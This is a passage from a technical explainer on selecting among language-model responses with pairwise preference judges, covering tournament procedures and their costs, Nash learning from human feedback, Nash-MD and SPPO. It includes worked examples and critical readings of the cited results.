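Most rules for combining pairwise verdicts need a score for every pair, which takes a lot of compute with a joint pairwise model. Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 240 runs. If the prompt and each response have 500 tokens, each run processes 1,500 tokens, for a total of 360,000. A scalar reward model or GPM processes only 16,000 tokens.

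The time a procedure takes also depends on whether its comparisons can run in parallel. No run in a full table depends on the result of another, so they can all be done at once, as Jiang and colleagues point out. With enough hardware, the full table takes no longer than a single comparison. Many procedures that make fewer comparisons use early verdicts to choose the next pairs, so some comparisons have to wait for others.

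The table shows what each procedure requires for 16 candidates when every comparison covers both orders. The last column assumes that one candidate is the best, the other 15 are evenly matched, each comparison involving the best candidate is correct 90% of the time, and errors are independent.

| Procedure | Comparisons | Tokens read | Rounds, one after another | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
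| Full table, most wins | 120 | 360,000 | 1 | 96% |
| Single sequential pass | 15 | 45,000 | 15 | 46% |
| Knockout | 15 | 45,000 | 4 | 66% |
| Knockout, three votes per match | 45 | 135,000 | 4 | 89% |
| Merge sort | up to 49 | up to 147,000 | up to 26 | 66% |
| Three random opponents each, highest win rate | 48 | 144,000 | 1 | 37% |
| Scalar filter keeps four, then all pairs | 6 | 34,000 | 2 | 81% if the filter keeps the best |

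### A single pass through the list

The 2022 version of PairRanker used a single sequential pass. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the candidates and made the first one the leader. The ranker then compared the leader with each remaining candidate in turn, and the winner of each comparison became the leader. This took N − 1 comparisons for N candidates.

If the ranker makes no errors, a Condorcet winner always wins, because it takes the lead on its turn and then beats every later candidate. When the best candidates form a cycle, the winner depends on the order in which they are compared. In the four-candidate table from the previous section, for example, A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D.

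| Order | Results | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A beats B, C beats A, C beats D | C |
| B, C, A, D | B beats C, A beats B, A beats D | A |
| C, A, B, D | C beats A, B beats C, B beats D | B |

The last member of the cycle to enter always wins, because the leader it meets is the one member it beats. Shuffling the list therefore picks a member of the cycle at random. The margins don't affect the result, even though A beats B by 2.0 and the other two margins in the cycle are only 0.4.

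Random errors also favour candidates that come later. At the table's 90% accuracy, the best of 16 candidates wins 90% of the time if it comes last but only 21% of the time if it comes first, because it must then win 15 comparisons in a row.

Position bias can add to this problem. The pass in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) always puts the leader first, so a model that favours the first response will keep weak leaders, and one that favours the second will replace good ones. PairRanker avoids this by scoring both orders in every comparison.

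In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the sequential pass did almost as well as the full table with MaxLogits.

| Task and model that wrote the candidates | Measure | Default output | Sequential pass | Full table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, PEGASUS | ROUGE-1 | 44.56 | 47.29 | 47.39 |
| News summaries, GPT-3 | ROUGE-1 | 37.96 | 40.41 | 40.48 |
| Sentences from given concepts, GPT-3 | CIDEr | 11.12 | 13.85 | 14.07 |

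The pass keeps 93% to 97% of the full table's gain in these rows. But on measures of word overlap, the second-best summary scores nearly as well as the best. Choosing the wrong candidate matters more when answers are either right or wrong.

Jiang and colleagues also tried repeating the pass and choosing the most frequent winner. This worked well with few comparisons, but with more comparisons, filling in more of the table and applying MaxLogits worked better.

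### Knockout tournaments

A knockout pairs the candidates at random, eliminates the loser of each match and repeats until one is left. It also takes N − 1 comparisons, but the matches in a round can run in parallel, so 16 candidates need only four rounds. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) used a knockout to let a language model choose among its own responses.

The draw matters when there is a cycle. In the four-candidate example, whichever member of the cycle meets D in the first round wins the tournament, because it beats the winner of the match between the other two members.

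A knockout handles random errors better than a sequential pass does. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, analysed problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose each candidate is correct with probability p, and the judge picks the correct one with probability q when a correct and an incorrect candidate meet. After one round, a surviving candidate is correct with probability

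p + (2q − 1) × p × (1 − p)

If p is 0.3 and q is 0.8, this probability rises to 0.43, 0.57, 0.72 and finally 0.84 over four rounds. It approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows. In a sequential pass with the same p and q, the chance that the leader is correct levels off at 0.63, however long the list is. Every challenger has a 70% chance of being wrong, so a mistaken verdict often replaces a correct leader with a wrong answer. In later rounds of a knockout, opponents are more often correct, so a correct answer is less likely to lose to a wrong one.

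Chen and colleagues' guarantee requires q to be above one half for every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution. If the judge consistently prefers one particular wrong answer, generating more candidates makes that answer more likely to appear and win. Repeating each match and taking the majority verdict doesn't correct this error. Repetition helps only when the judge's verdicts vary by chance, and a classifier like PairRM normally gives the same score each time.

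*PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a knockout tournament to select solutions to mathematics problems. The judge, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, reads two solutions, writes out its reasoning and labels each one correct or incorrect. The tournament only pairs solutions with different final answers. If the judge labels both correct, one advances at random, and if it labels both incorrect, both are eliminated. The tournament ends early if all remaining solutions have the same final answer.

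The table gives average accuracy over three language models and pools of 16, 32 and 64 solutions.

| Way of choosing | MATH-500 | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Joint pairwise model without written reasoning | 62.4% | 27.8% |
| EurusRM-7B, a scalar reward model | 66.1% | 30.0% |
| Most common answer | 69.4% | 32.8% |
| PairJudge RM with knockout | 73.0% | 33.9% |

On Olympiad Bench, choosing the most common answer still worked better in two of the nine combinations of language model and pool size. PairJudge RM's lead over the reward models probably comes more from the judge's written reasoning and training data than from the knockout. Liu and colleagues also trained a critic on the same problems to reason about one solution at a time. When they discarded the solutions it rejected and took the most common remaining answer, accuracy on MATH-500 was less than one point below PairJudge RM's.

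*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) compared tournament formats using the same judges. A Swiss tournament pairs candidates with similar records and eliminates no one, while double elimination removes a candidate after its second loss. GPT-5.2 wrote eight answers to each of 300 chess problems that asked for a legal destination square. In every match, five GPT-5-mini judges each voted on a different aspect, such as logical soundness.

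| Way of choosing | Matches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 0 | 57.3% |
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| Full table, most wins | 28 | 75.7% |
| Always a correct answer if there is one | – | 80.0% |

Guan and Du conclude that the knockout captures most of the available signal, and it does achieve about two-thirds of the full table's gain. But when the pool contains a correct answer and the knockout picks a wrong one, the full table picks a correct one more than half the time. An unlucky draw doesn't explain the difference, since the knockout's accuracy was between 68.7% and 71.3% across five random draws. The smaller differences between formats are less reliable. For example, when choosing among GPT-5.2's answers for the best chess move, the knockout did slightly better than the Swiss and double-elimination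 formats.

### Sorting the candidates

Sorting algorithms such as merge sort and heapsort rank all N candidates with about N log N comparisons. They are useful when a developer needs more than the winner, such as both the best and worst responses for a training pair.

Sorting doesn't necessarily pick the winner more reliably. Merge sort combines short sorted lists into longer ones by repeatedly comparing the top remaining candidate from each list. To finish first overall, a candidate only has to win the first comparison of each merge it takes part in, as in a knockout tournament. The other comparisons determine the lower ranks.

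The algorithms also assume transitivity. If A has beaten B and B has beaten C, merge sort may place A above C without comparing them. It can therefore miss a cycle, and one wrong verdict can misplace several candidates. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) surveys methods with guarantees for noisy verdicts. Finding a nearly best item takes a number of comparisons proportional to N, and finding a nearly correct ranking takes slightly more than N log N. Both guarantees assume strong stochastic transitivity, which rules out cycles.

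Qin and colleagues (2023) tested several procedures for Pairwise Ranking Prompting, using FLAN-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter language model, to rerank the top 100 passages from a keyword search. Comparing every pair in both orders took 9,900 calls per query. A sliding-window procedure instead starts at the bottom of the list, compares neighbouring passages and moves the winner up. One pass brings one passage to the top, so ten passes determine the top ten.

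The table shows NDCG@10, which measures the quality of the first ten results on a scale from 0 to 100. The keyword search scored 50.58 on the 43 queries of the first test set. The second column gives the average score on seven other datasets.

| Procedure | TREC-DL2019 | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 72.42 | 52.78 |
| Heapsort | 71.88 | 49.79 |
| Sliding window, ten passes | 72.65 | 53.55 |

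The sliding window's higher average comes entirely from Touché, a dataset on which the original keyword order beat every reranker. The window keeps more of that order, which helped there. Comparing all pairs was slightly better on average across the other six datasets.

The window method depends on the initial order. When that order was reversed on TREC-DL2019, NDCG@10 hardly changed for all pairs (72.40), but it fell to 64.84 for ten passes of the window and from 57.58 to 26.04 for a single pass. The single pass's NDCG@1, which measures only the top result, fell less, from 78.29 to 71.32, so one pass still found a good first passage but left the rest in poor order.

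### Comparing a sample of pairs

Another way to save computation is to compare only some of the pairs. Chen and colleagues propose a league that compares each candidate with K random opponents and selects the candidate with the highest win rate. All the comparisons can run in parallel. The league can still select a correct solution when the judge always gets certain pairs wrong, as long as some correct solution has a higher average win rate than every incorrect one.

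Comparing each candidate with a few random opponents uses most comparisons on candidates with little chance of winning. In the 16-candidate example, giving each candidate three random opponents takes 48 comparisons and finds the best candidate only 37% of the time. With so few matches, weaker candidates often win all of theirs by luck. A knockout with three votes per match uses 45 comparisons and succeeds 89% of the time if the errors are independent.

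Win rates are also misleading when candidates face opponents of different strength. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new response with the current best, median and worst, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to correct for the choice of opponents. Suppose we compare only three pairs from the four-candidate table. B beats D by 1.0 in log-odds, A beats D by 1.0, and C beats A by 0.4. B has won its only match and A has won one of two, but a fit to these log-odds gives A and B the same reward, 1.0 above D.

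The missing comparisons have to be inferred from the fit, and in this example the fit doesn't recover that A beats B by 2.0. The cycle can't be detected from these three pairs either, because they don't form a triangle. The comparisons must also link all the candidates, directly or through other candidates, because the relative rewards of two unlinked groups are undetermined.

Choosing pairs adaptively can make each comparison more informative. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) describes methods that repeatedly fit scores and then compare items whose scores are close, on the assumption that those pairs are the most informative. This adds waiting time, because each new set of pairs depends on the latest scores.

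### Filtering first, and measured waiting times

A scalar reward model can score all the candidates and pass the best few to a joint model. In the 16-candidate example, scoring every candidate requires reading 16,000 tokens and comparing every pair among the best four requires another 18,000, for a total of 34,000, which is fewer than a knockout requires. This method beats a single-vote knockout if the scalar model keeps the best candidate in its top four at least 81% of the time.

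The joint model can't recover a candidate that the filter has removed. The filter also brings back the limits of using a single score for each candidate. If it uses the Bradley-Terry rewards from the four-candidate table and keeps two candidates, A and C remain and C wins. The filter removes B, the only candidate that beats C, before the two can be compared.

Wu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Optimization Unlocks Real-Time Pairwise Reranking*, describe a system at the bank Capital One that reranks documents from an internal search, most of them about 500 tokens long. They cut the time per query from 61.36 seconds to 0.37 seconds on four A100 GPUs. Recall@1, the share of queries for which the right document comes first, was 0.42 and 0.50 on the two datasets before reranking.

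| Change, added to those above | Seconds per query | Recall@1, first dataset | Recall@1, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise reranking with FLAN-UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 61.36 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Smaller model, FLAN-T5-XL (about 3 billion) | 22.50 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Rerank the top 5 documents instead of 25 | 3.27 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers | 2.23 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
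| One order per pair | 1.11 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Output limited to one token | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Wu and colleagues call the overall loss of accuracy insignificant, but the filter lowered the score on the first dataset by seven points, about 40% of the gain from reranking. The reported figures also don't quite fit the description of the filter. Reordering five documents can't change whether the right one is among them, yet recall@5 on the first dataset rose from 0.68 to 0.72 after reranking.

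Comparing each pair in one order instead of both halved the time without changing recall. The system always puts the document with the lower search rank first, which Wu and colleagues hoped would reduce position bias. This ordering can't be used for shuffled responses with no initial ranking.

The final system makes a single pass, so five documents need four comparisons, and each comparison takes about 0.09 seconds. At that speed, a sequential pass through 16 candidates would take about 1.4 seconds. If the hardware could run comparisons in parallel, a knockout would take about 0.4 seconds and a full table about 0.1. PairRM has about a seventh as many parameters as FLAN-T5-XL and generates no text, so each of its comparisons should take less computation for texts of the same length.

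## The Nash equilibrium as a training target

Developers who train a policy with a scalar reward model aim for a high average reward. A pairwise model doesn't assign each response a reward, and when preferences form a cycle, every response loses to another. Munos and colleagues instead took their training target from game theory, in a method they call Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF).

### The preference game

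Two players each choose a policy. Both policies write a response to the same prompt, and the first player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response. The second player's payoff is one minus that probability. On average, the first player receives the win rate of its policy π against the other policy π′:

P(π beats π′) = average of P(y beats y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′

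Each player wants the policy with the highest worst-case win rate across all opponents. When the number of responses is finite, von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that, for some win rate v, the first player has a policy that secures at least v against every opponent, and the second has a policy that holds the first to at most v. The second player can therefore secure a win rate of 1 − v. Both players have the same options, so they can secure the same win rate, and v must be one half.

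A policy that wins at least half the time against every opponent is a Nash equilibrium policy, because if both players use it, neither can gain by switching. When one response beats all the others, the equilibrium policy always writes that response. When the responses form a cycle, it mixes them. For example, if there are three responses and each beats the next with probability 0.7, it writes each one a third of the time. Every response wins half the time on average against that mixture, so no opponent can win more often than that.

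The weights are unequal when some preferences in the cycle are stronger than others. With three responses, each response's weight is proportional to how far the preference between the other two is from 50%. In the four-candidate table used earlier to compare ranking rules, A beats B with probability 0.88, B beats C and C beats A with probability 0.60 each, and D loses to all three. The equilibrium policy produces C 66% of the time, A and B 17% each, and D never. Removing D or adding copies of it doesn't change these weights, although doing so changed the winner under the rules that average each candidate's results.

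Voting theorists had already studied the same solution, which they call a maximal lottery. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace it to Germain Kreweras in the 1960s and to later work by Peter Fishburn. Researchers who study learning from noisy comparisons call it the von Neumann winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a test with a simulated population whose preferences among three colours formed a cycle. After training, the language model named each colour about 33% of the time.

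### Three groups of people

Munos and colleagues use a small example to compare the equilibrium with reward maximization. Group 1 always prefers A to B, group 2 always prefers B to C, and group 3 always prefers C to A. On every other pair, each group is evenly split. Group 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and each of the other two makes up 1/3 + ε/2.

Group 1 always picks A over B, and everyone else does so half the time, so

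P(A beats B) = (1/3 − ε) + (2/3 + ε)/2 = 2/3 − ε/2

In the same way, B beats C and C beats A with probability 2/3 + ε/4 each. For small ε, the majority preferences form a cycle. The probability that A beats B exceeds 1/2 by 1/6 − ε/2, and the other two probabilities each exceed 1/2 by 1/6 + ε/4. The equilibrium weights are therefore 1/3 + ε/2 each for A and B, and 1/3 − ε for C.

A Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by their average win rate. B has the highest average when ε is positive and A has the highest when ε is negative, so a policy that only maximizes reward switches abruptly between them when ε changes sign.

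| | ε = −0.01 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (A over B) | 34.3% | 32.3% | 23.3% |
| Group 2 (B over C) | 32.8% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Group 3 (C over A) | 32.8% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Equilibrium weights of A, B, C | 32.8%, 32.8%, 34.3% | 33.8%, 33.8%, 32.3% | 38.3%, 38.3%, 23.3% |
| Reward maximization | always A | always B | always B |

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium better reflects the population's diversity and is less sensitive to small changes in it. The jump, however, appears only when the KL penalty that most developers use is absent or very weak. At ε = 0.01, the fitted rewards are about 0.01 for B, 0 for C and −0.01 for A. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces all three equally often, the reward-based optimum produces B 37% of the time, C 33% and A 30%.

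### Nash-MD

NLHF normally includes a KL penalty too, because the preference model is most reliable on responses similar to its training data. Each player pays for its own distance from the reference policy:

payoff = P(π beats π′) − β × KL(π, reference) + β × KL(π′, reference)

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. The equilibrium policy has the same form as the solution behind DPO, but the reward of a response is its win rate against the policy itself:

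π*(y) is proportional to reference(y) × e^( P(y beats π*) / β )

The guarantee is now weaker, because an opponent can win more than half of the comparisons if it is further from the reference policy than π* is.

Since π* appears on both sides of the formula, training has to approach it step by step. The obvious method is self-play, which raises the probability of responses that beat the current policy. But if C beats A, B beats C, and A beats B, the policy can keep shifting from A to C to B and back to A. The average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium, but the latest policy may not. Using the average would require storing every past version of a large model.

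Nash-MD, short for Nash mirror descent, avoids this by changing the opponent. Each round has two steps, where η is the step size:

mixture(y) is proportional to policy(y)^(1 − ηβ) × reference(y)^(ηβ)

new policy(y) is proportional to mixture(y) × e^( η × P(y beats mixture) )

The first step forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference. The second shifts probability towards responses that beat this mixture more often. In the earlier 0.7 cycle, suppose the current policy produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, while the reference produces all three equally often. With η = 1 and β = 0.25, the mixture produces A 70.4% of the time and B and C 14.8% each. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of the time, B 39% and C 61%. The new policy therefore produces A 70.3% of the time, B 13.2% and C 16.5%.

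Munos and colleagues prove that each round satisfies

KL(π*, new policy) ≤ (1 − ηβ) × KL(π*, old policy) + 2η²

The pull towards the reference removes a fraction ηβ of the distance to the equilibrium, and the step adds an error of at most 2η². The proof requires the opponent to be the mixture, because π* scores at least one half against any opponent in the penalized game. With suitably shrinking steps, the distance after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). The latest policy therefore converges to the equilibrium, and each round requires only the current policy and the reference.

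Playing against the current policy with the same pull toward the reference policy also converges, but the proven convergence rate depends on the smallest probability in the reference policy, which is practically zero for a language model. Nash-MD's bound doesn't depend on that probability, though it can still be loose. With β = 0.008 and 10,000 rounds, the values in the experiment below, it only guarantees a KL divergence of at most 12.5.

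The proof also assumes exact updates to a table of probabilities. For a language model, Munos and colleagues instead take one gradient step at a time. They mix the two models' next-token logits because normalizing a mixture over all possible responses is infeasible, so the opponent differs somewhat from the one in the proof.

### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. All policies started from the same T5X-L model, fine-tuned on example summaries, which also served as the reference. The preference model and the RLHF baseline's reward model were the T5X-XL models compared earlier (about 78% and 76% accurate, respectively), both trained on 92,820 comparisons.

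Each policy trained for 10,000 steps. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compared 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies, which gives a sampling error of at most 2.3 points. The experiment varied the weight of the reference in the opponent. A weight of 0 is plain self-play, and a weight of 1 means training only against the fixed reference.

| Policy | Win rate against the reference | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
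|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – | 51.1% |
| Self-play (weight 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% | – |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| Fixed opponent (weight 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

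The policy with weight 0.125 beat all 13 others in the experiment, including four whose opponents used running averages of past parameters. An equilibrium policy would have to do this, but beating 13 policies doesn't show that no other policy could beat it. The results also don't change smoothly with the weight. The dip at 0.25 is too large to be explained by sampling error, so training the same setting twice might give noticeably different results.

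The policy trained only against the reference did worst, even against the reference. Munos and colleagues suggest that it may have exploited flaws in the preference model. But then it should have scored well against the reference under the preference model and penalty used in training, since it was trained to maximize that score, and it scored lowest. A more likely cause is that it soon won nearly every comparison with such a weak opponent, which left little to learn from.

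Munos and colleagues say the experiment wasn't meant to show that NLHF is better than RLHF. The two methods used different preference models and penalty strengths (0.008 and 0.05). The preference model's two-point advantage in accuracy probably doesn't explain Nash-MD's lead, because self-play used the same model and did no better than RLHF. The results also provide little evidence about cycles. One of the running-average policies beat RLHF, RLHF beat self-play, and self-play beat that running-average policy, but all three win rates were between 51.0% and 51.2%, well within sampling error.

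### Whether a mixture is desirable

Randomizing protects the policy's average win rate, but each user receives a single response. In the 0.7 cycle, 70% of people would prefer a particular alternative to whatever response the policy draws. Two users with the same question may also get answers that take opposite sides.

One reply is that any fixed choice has the same weakness. Halpern and colleagues point out that a deterministic target has to break the cycle at an arbitrary point. They also report a guarantee about welfare, assuming that people's utilities lie in a fixed range and that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model. When choices follow utilities closely, no method that uses only anonymous pairwise verdicts can guarantee a substantially larger share of the best achievable average utility than the equilibrium does.

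The equilibrium also randomizes only when it has to. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, studied which payoffs preserve this property by replacing the preference probability t with a function Ψ(t). If there are no ties, the equilibrium always picks the Condorcet winner, when there is one, exactly when

Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2, and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t above it

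A preference model can therefore get the probabilities wrong and still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as it picks the right winner in every pair and scores identical responses at 50%.

Without a Condorcet winner, the policy should ideally stay within the Smith set, a property Shi and colleagues call Smith consistency. For payoffs that are continuous at 1/2, this also requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2). The plain probability and the log-odds both meet this condition, though they give different mixtures. In the four-candidate example, log-odds payoffs raise C's weight from 66% to 71%. A preference model with position bias can violate the condition, and Shi and colleagues list PairRanker among the models that don't guarantee it. Averaging over both orders of the responses restores the symmetry.

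A mixture over the Smith set still doesn't represent groups in proportion to their size. In Munos and colleagues' example at ε = 0.1, group 3 makes up 38.3% of people and prefers C to A, yet the policy writes C only 23.3% of the time. Group 1 is the smallest, but the policy writes its preferred response, A, 38.3% of the time. If A and B are the only responses and 60% of people prefer A, the equilibrium policy never writes B.

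Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff learnable from pairwise preferences guarantees a unique equilibrium matching a target policy that reflects the diversity of preferences, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds. But producing responses in proportion to how many people prefer them isn't clearly better when each user sees one response. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, always writing A gives 60% of them the response they prefer, while writing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time does so for only 52% on average.

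The case for diversity is stronger when users can choose among several responses. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) considers a policy that offers k samples and lets the user pick a favourite. If 51% of people prefer A to B, the equilibrium policy offers k copies of A, and a rival that offers B still wins 49% of the time.

Cai and Zheng propose a game in which k + 1 players each offer one response. When all of them use the same equilibrium policy, each wins 1/(k + 1) of the time and none can gain by switching policies. Any rival response therefore beats all k samples from this policy at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, so one of the samples wins at least k/(k + 1) of the time, or about 91% for ten samples. No method can guarantee more in general.

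Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact duplicate of a response doesn't affect the Nash equilibrium, or maximal lottery, but adding a near-duplicate can, however close it is to the original. Suppose response A beats every other response. If someone adds a paraphrase of A that also beats all the others, and beats A with probability 0.501, the equilibrium moves all its weight from A to the paraphrase.

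### Errors in the preference model

The quality of the equilibrium depends on the accuracy of the preference model that defines the game. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a "fragile consensus", where a policy concentrates on responses whose small leads may be noise. For example, if the model estimates that A beats B with probability 0.51, the equilibrium policy without a penalty always produces A, even though it should always produce B if the true probability is 0.49.

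The KL penalty softens this only if it is strong enough. If the reference model produces responses A and B equally often, an estimated probability of 0.51 that A is preferred to B gives A a weight of 52% at β = 0.1, but 78% at β = 0.008, the value in the summarization experiment.

Ahmed and colleagues let the opponent also choose the preference probabilities, from a set of values close to the estimates. The policy then has to do as well as possible under the least favourable probabilities in that set. In small games with known probabilities, this improved the worst-case result over Nash-MD on every prompt. On TL;DR summaries, outside language-model judges preferred the robust policy to Nash-MD in five of six configurations. The developer has to decide how large an error to guard against, and the method can't correct an error outside the chosen set.

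### Faster convergence and missing data

The KL penalty makes the game easier to solve but changes its equilibrium. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved a convergence result for the original game, without the penalty, in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. They measure a policy's distance from equilibrium by its duality gap, which is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds one half. A gap of 0.02 means that no opponent wins more than 51% of the time.

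Optimistic multiplicative weights update uses the previous round's payoffs to forecast the next round's, which reduces the policy's circling around the equilibrium. After an initial period, the latest policy converges with its error shrinking by a constant factor per step, so reducing the error tenfold takes a fixed number of extra steps. For earlier methods whose latest policy converges, the same reduction multiplies the proven number of steps by about ten or a hundred.

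The proof assumes that some equilibrium gives every possible response a positive probability. This is unrealistic for a language model, which can write gibberish that loses to every sensible answer. Even the four-candidate example violates the assumption, because its equilibrium gives D zero probability. The bound on the initial period also grows with the sixth power of 1/p, where p is the smallest equilibrium probability.

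Most convergence proofs also assume that the algorithm can look up every preference. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where it must instead request judgments on responses it has sampled. If the reference policy almost never generates an important response, training on the policy's own samples may not discover it. The paper constructs an example where the number of samples required grows exponentially with 1/β. At β = 0.01, its bound implies at least a 50% chance of failure after nine billion samples.

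Their remedy trains a second policy to search for opponents in poorly explored parts of the game. A practical version, used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, consistently outperformed the RLHF and NLHF methods they compared it with.

### Approximating the equilibrium without training

A developer can also solve a small version of the game for each prompt. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes Best-of-Nash, which samples N responses from an unchanged language model and compares every pair. It then finds the equilibrium mixture of the N candidates by linear programming, a method for optimizing under linear constraints, and draws the final response from that mixture. Applied to the four-candidate table, it would return C 66% of the time. A second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated simple updates and averages the resulting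 policies.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, Best-of-Nash has a duality gap of at most 3 × e × C. Here e is the preference model's typical error on pairs from the language model, and C measures how well the language model covers the possible responses. They define C as a maximum over all policies, so it equals one divided by the probability of the least likely response. Since the gap can never exceed 1, an error of 0.1 makes the bound uninformative with four or more possible responses. Hosseini and colleagues also show that in the worst case no algorithm can do much better.

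The experimental results are more encouraging than the bound. Both algorithms clearly beat the unchanged language model on TL;DR and on two datasets of general instructions, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. On TL;DR, they also matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model. They avoid training the model but need a full table of comparisons for every prompt.

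## Self-play algorithms that train on win rates

Nash-MD compares fresh responses at every gradient step. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPPO, which uses a few large rounds to look for an equilibrium of the same game without the KL penalty. In each round, the current policy generates several responses to each of thousands of prompts, and a preference oracle, which can be any source of verdicts, compares them. Wu and colleagues used PairRM as the oracle. The policy then trains on the results, and the next round starts from the updated policy.

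### From win rates to a squared error

SPPO starts from a standard rule for solving games, called multiplicative weights. The rule multiplies the probability of each response y by the exponential of its win rate w(y) against the current policy:

new policy(y) = old policy(y) × e^( η × w(y) ) / Z

The step size η controls how far the policy moves. The normalizing term Z makes the new probabilities add up to one, but computing it exactly would require every possible response. Taking logarithms turns it into a constant that all responses to a prompt share:

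log( new policy(y) / old policy(y) ) = η × w(y) − log Z

Wu and colleagues replace log Z with η/2 and fit the equation by least squares, on responses sampled from the old policy:

loss = [ log( new policy(y) / old policy(y) ) − η × ( w(y) − 1/2 ) ]²

A response that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability, and one that wins more often should gain.

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6, and C beats A with 0.6. The old policy produces each response a third of the time, and η = 1.

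| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the old policy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| New probability, exact rule | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| Target with log Z replaced by η/2 | 36.8% | 30.2% | 33.3% |

The targets add up to 100.3%, so the constant makes almost no difference here.

SPPO also gives each response its own target, whereas DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-ratios and so can fall while both responses become less likely. If a and b are the winner's and loser's log-ratios divided by η, SPPO's loss for a single pair whose winner is preferred with certainty is proportional to (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)². This expression is 0 when a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, and 2 when a = −0.5 and b = −1.5. DPO's loss is the same in both cases because the gap is still 1.

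### What the proof covers and what practice does

Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all T rounds approaches the equilibrium. Its duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so making the gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. The proof assumes the exact normalizing term, a network that can fit every target perfectly, and a step size that shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows.

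The last policy has no such guarantee. When the equilibrium gives every response some probability, the exact rule moves the policy away from the equilibrium, so the policy circles it at a growing distance. In the example, the equilibrium produces C 67% of the time and A and B 17% each, yet the first update raises the probability of A, and the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy grows from 0.231 to 0.234. The divergence grows because the equilibrium policy wins exactly half the time against any opponent in such a game, while log Z is always at least η/2.

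Wu and colleagues ran three rounds with η = 1,000, used a different third of about 60,000 prompts in each round, and kept the last policy. The theorem's bound is too loose to be useful after so few rounds. For example, an opponent might always write one response whose probability under the starting policy is e^−100, which is not unusual for a few hundred tokens. It would take more than 200 rounds before the bound ruled out that this opponent beats the average policy every time.

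Wu and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and counted each response's comparison with itself as a tie, so estimated win rates range from 0.1 to 0.9. The large step size gives a response with a win rate of 0.9 a target log-ratio of 400, which would multiply its probability by e^400. One pass through the data at a low learning rate is unlikely to come close to that. While the log-ratio is small compared with its target, the loss pushes each response's probability up or down roughly in proportion to the response's win rate minus one half.

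SPPO's update is close to a policy gradient, a basic form of reinforcement learning that raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. Wu and colleagues derive this connection and describe SPPO as a "semi-online" version because it draws samples once per round instead of at every step. On this reading, the constant serves as a baseline and needn't equal log Z.

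Wu and colleagues replace log Z with η/2, which is often inaccurate. They show that log Z approaches η/2 if every preference is a coin flip and the number of responses grows without limit. If the responses instead have a strict order, log Z approaches log((e^η − 1)/η), which is about 0.54 for η = 1 but 993 for η = 1,000, nearly twice the value they used. Even in the coin-flip case, the approximation needs far more than η responses, and they sampled five. The algorithm as implemented is therefore better understood as reinforcement learning on win rates than as an approximate solution of the game.

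### Relatives of SPPO

Several other methods start from the same exponential rule or a close variant. Wu and colleagues describe three of them:

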